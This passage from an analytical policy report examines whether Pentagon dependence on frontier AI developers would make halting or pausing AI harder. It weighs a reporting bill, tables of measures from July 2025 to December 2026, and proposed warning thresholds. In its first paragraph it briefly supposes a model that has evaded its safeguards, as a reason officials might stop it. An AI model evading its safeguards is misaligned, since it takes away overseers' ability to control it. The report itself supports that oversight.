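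The bill would therefore improve the evidence about danger, the G in the earlier inequality, but add almost nothing about S, the capability a halt would give up. It could still make a halt easier, because officials who learned within a week that a model had evaded its safeguards would have a reason to stop it. Each of the four 2025 contracts meets the bill's $100 million test if the test counts contract ceilings, but not if it counts money obligated, which is $2 million on each. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it will lapse, though its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress.

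Other documents may provide evidence sooner. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense authorization act included a program for reporting and analyzing military AI incidents, according to a law-firm alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). If incidents include outages, the reports would show which work stops when a model is unavailable. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found lawmakers in both chambers pressing the Pentagon to set measures of its own success. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee must also report to Congress by January 31, 2027, though a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI warns that such committees can become a formality.

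### The measures at three dates

The Pentagon finished signing the four contracts in July 2025 and broke with Anthropic in February 2026. The last column describes early December 2026.

| Measure | July 2025 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-budget obligations to the four developers | About $8 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Frontier developers in use on classified networks | 1 known | 1, with two more newly signed | At least 2, of 3 with agreements |
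| Months to replace one | Unknown | A little over 7, measured afterward | Unknown until the next removal |
| Functions with no working fallback | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rules requiring the newest model | None known | 30-day goal; speed a criterion for awards | Same; no public clause requires delivery |
| Legal powers to compel supply | None known | Threatened, not invoked | Not invoked |
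| Official claims that a pause would harm operations | None known | None known | None known |

A third of the table's cells are unknown, including the whole row for fallbacks. "None known" doesn't rule out cases that aren't public, particularly threats and claims that officials may have made in secret. The table can't show whether reliance rose between July 2025 and December 2026, though it does show that the Pentagon became less exposed to any one developer and began asking for faster delivery of new models.

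Those two changes affect different kinds of halt, and one kind can get easier while the other gets harder. In an invented example, 20 intelligence teams have rebuilt their work around one developer's model. A year later there are three developers and 60 such teams, 20 for each developer. Removing one company still disrupts 20 teams, but they can now switch to either of the others. A halt covering every developer disrupts 60 teams, three times as many as before, and none of them can switch.

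It is better to read the seven measures separately for each kind of halt, because an average would hide the differences between them. The number of suppliers and the time needed to replace one show how hard it is to drop a company, while a lack of fallbacks shows how hard it is to switch everything off. Rules about future models are the best guide to how hard it would be to pause training.

### Where to set the warning levels

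The levels below are judgments, and someone more worried about AI, or less, could reasonably move them.

| Measure | Proposed warning level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-budget obligations | $400 million a year to frontier developers, two years running | Equals full use of the four 2025 ceilings, spread over two years |
| Suppliers on classified networks | Effective number below 1.5 | One developer does most of the work, as in early 2026 |
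| Replacement time | More than 12 months, with rivals already approved | Approval could no longer explain the delay |
| No working fallback | One function that commanders need the same day | A president might refuse a halt over a single gap in a war |
| Newest-model rules | A clause requiring a model not yet trained | A pause could become a breach of contract |
| Compelled supply | One order to keep providing a model its developer wants to withdraw | Other developers would expect the same |
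| Official statements | One specific claim, under oath, that outsiders have checked | Vague or company-drafted claims are cheap |

The spending level is the most arbitrary of the seven measures. It is about 50 times the known obligations on the four contracts, so crossing it would be a significant change and should prompt questions about how the models are used and whether they have fallbacks. But the Pentagon could spend that much and still switch off the models without much trouble. A confirmed function with no fallback would be cause for concern on its own. Supplier concentration is the least worrying measure for someone who cares mainly about a general halt, and in 2026 the Pentagon dealt with it by buying from more companies.

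Better reporting could make it look as if a halt were getting harder when it wasn't. If Congress passed the bill on reporting prototype agreements and the Pentagon entered its old ones, $77.5 billion could newly appear on USAspending. A chart of the Pentagon's obligations there would show a large jump, including on contracts with AI developers, even though no unit had changed how it worked. Comparing the contracts' start dates with the date of the new entries would reveal the error.

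The public measures could also fail to show that a halt has become harder. Suppose that in 2027 a command reassigns the analysts who used to check intelligence reports by hand, because the models inside Maven are faster. Palantir supplies the models under a license the military already holds, so contract obligations don't change. Three developers split the work evenly, the Pentagon approves a fourth in two months, and nobody threatens a company or testifies about a pause. None of the measures would show that a halt had become harder since 2026, and some might suggest it had become easier. Unless the command had tried working without the models, it would discover that it had no fallback only when ordered to turn them off.
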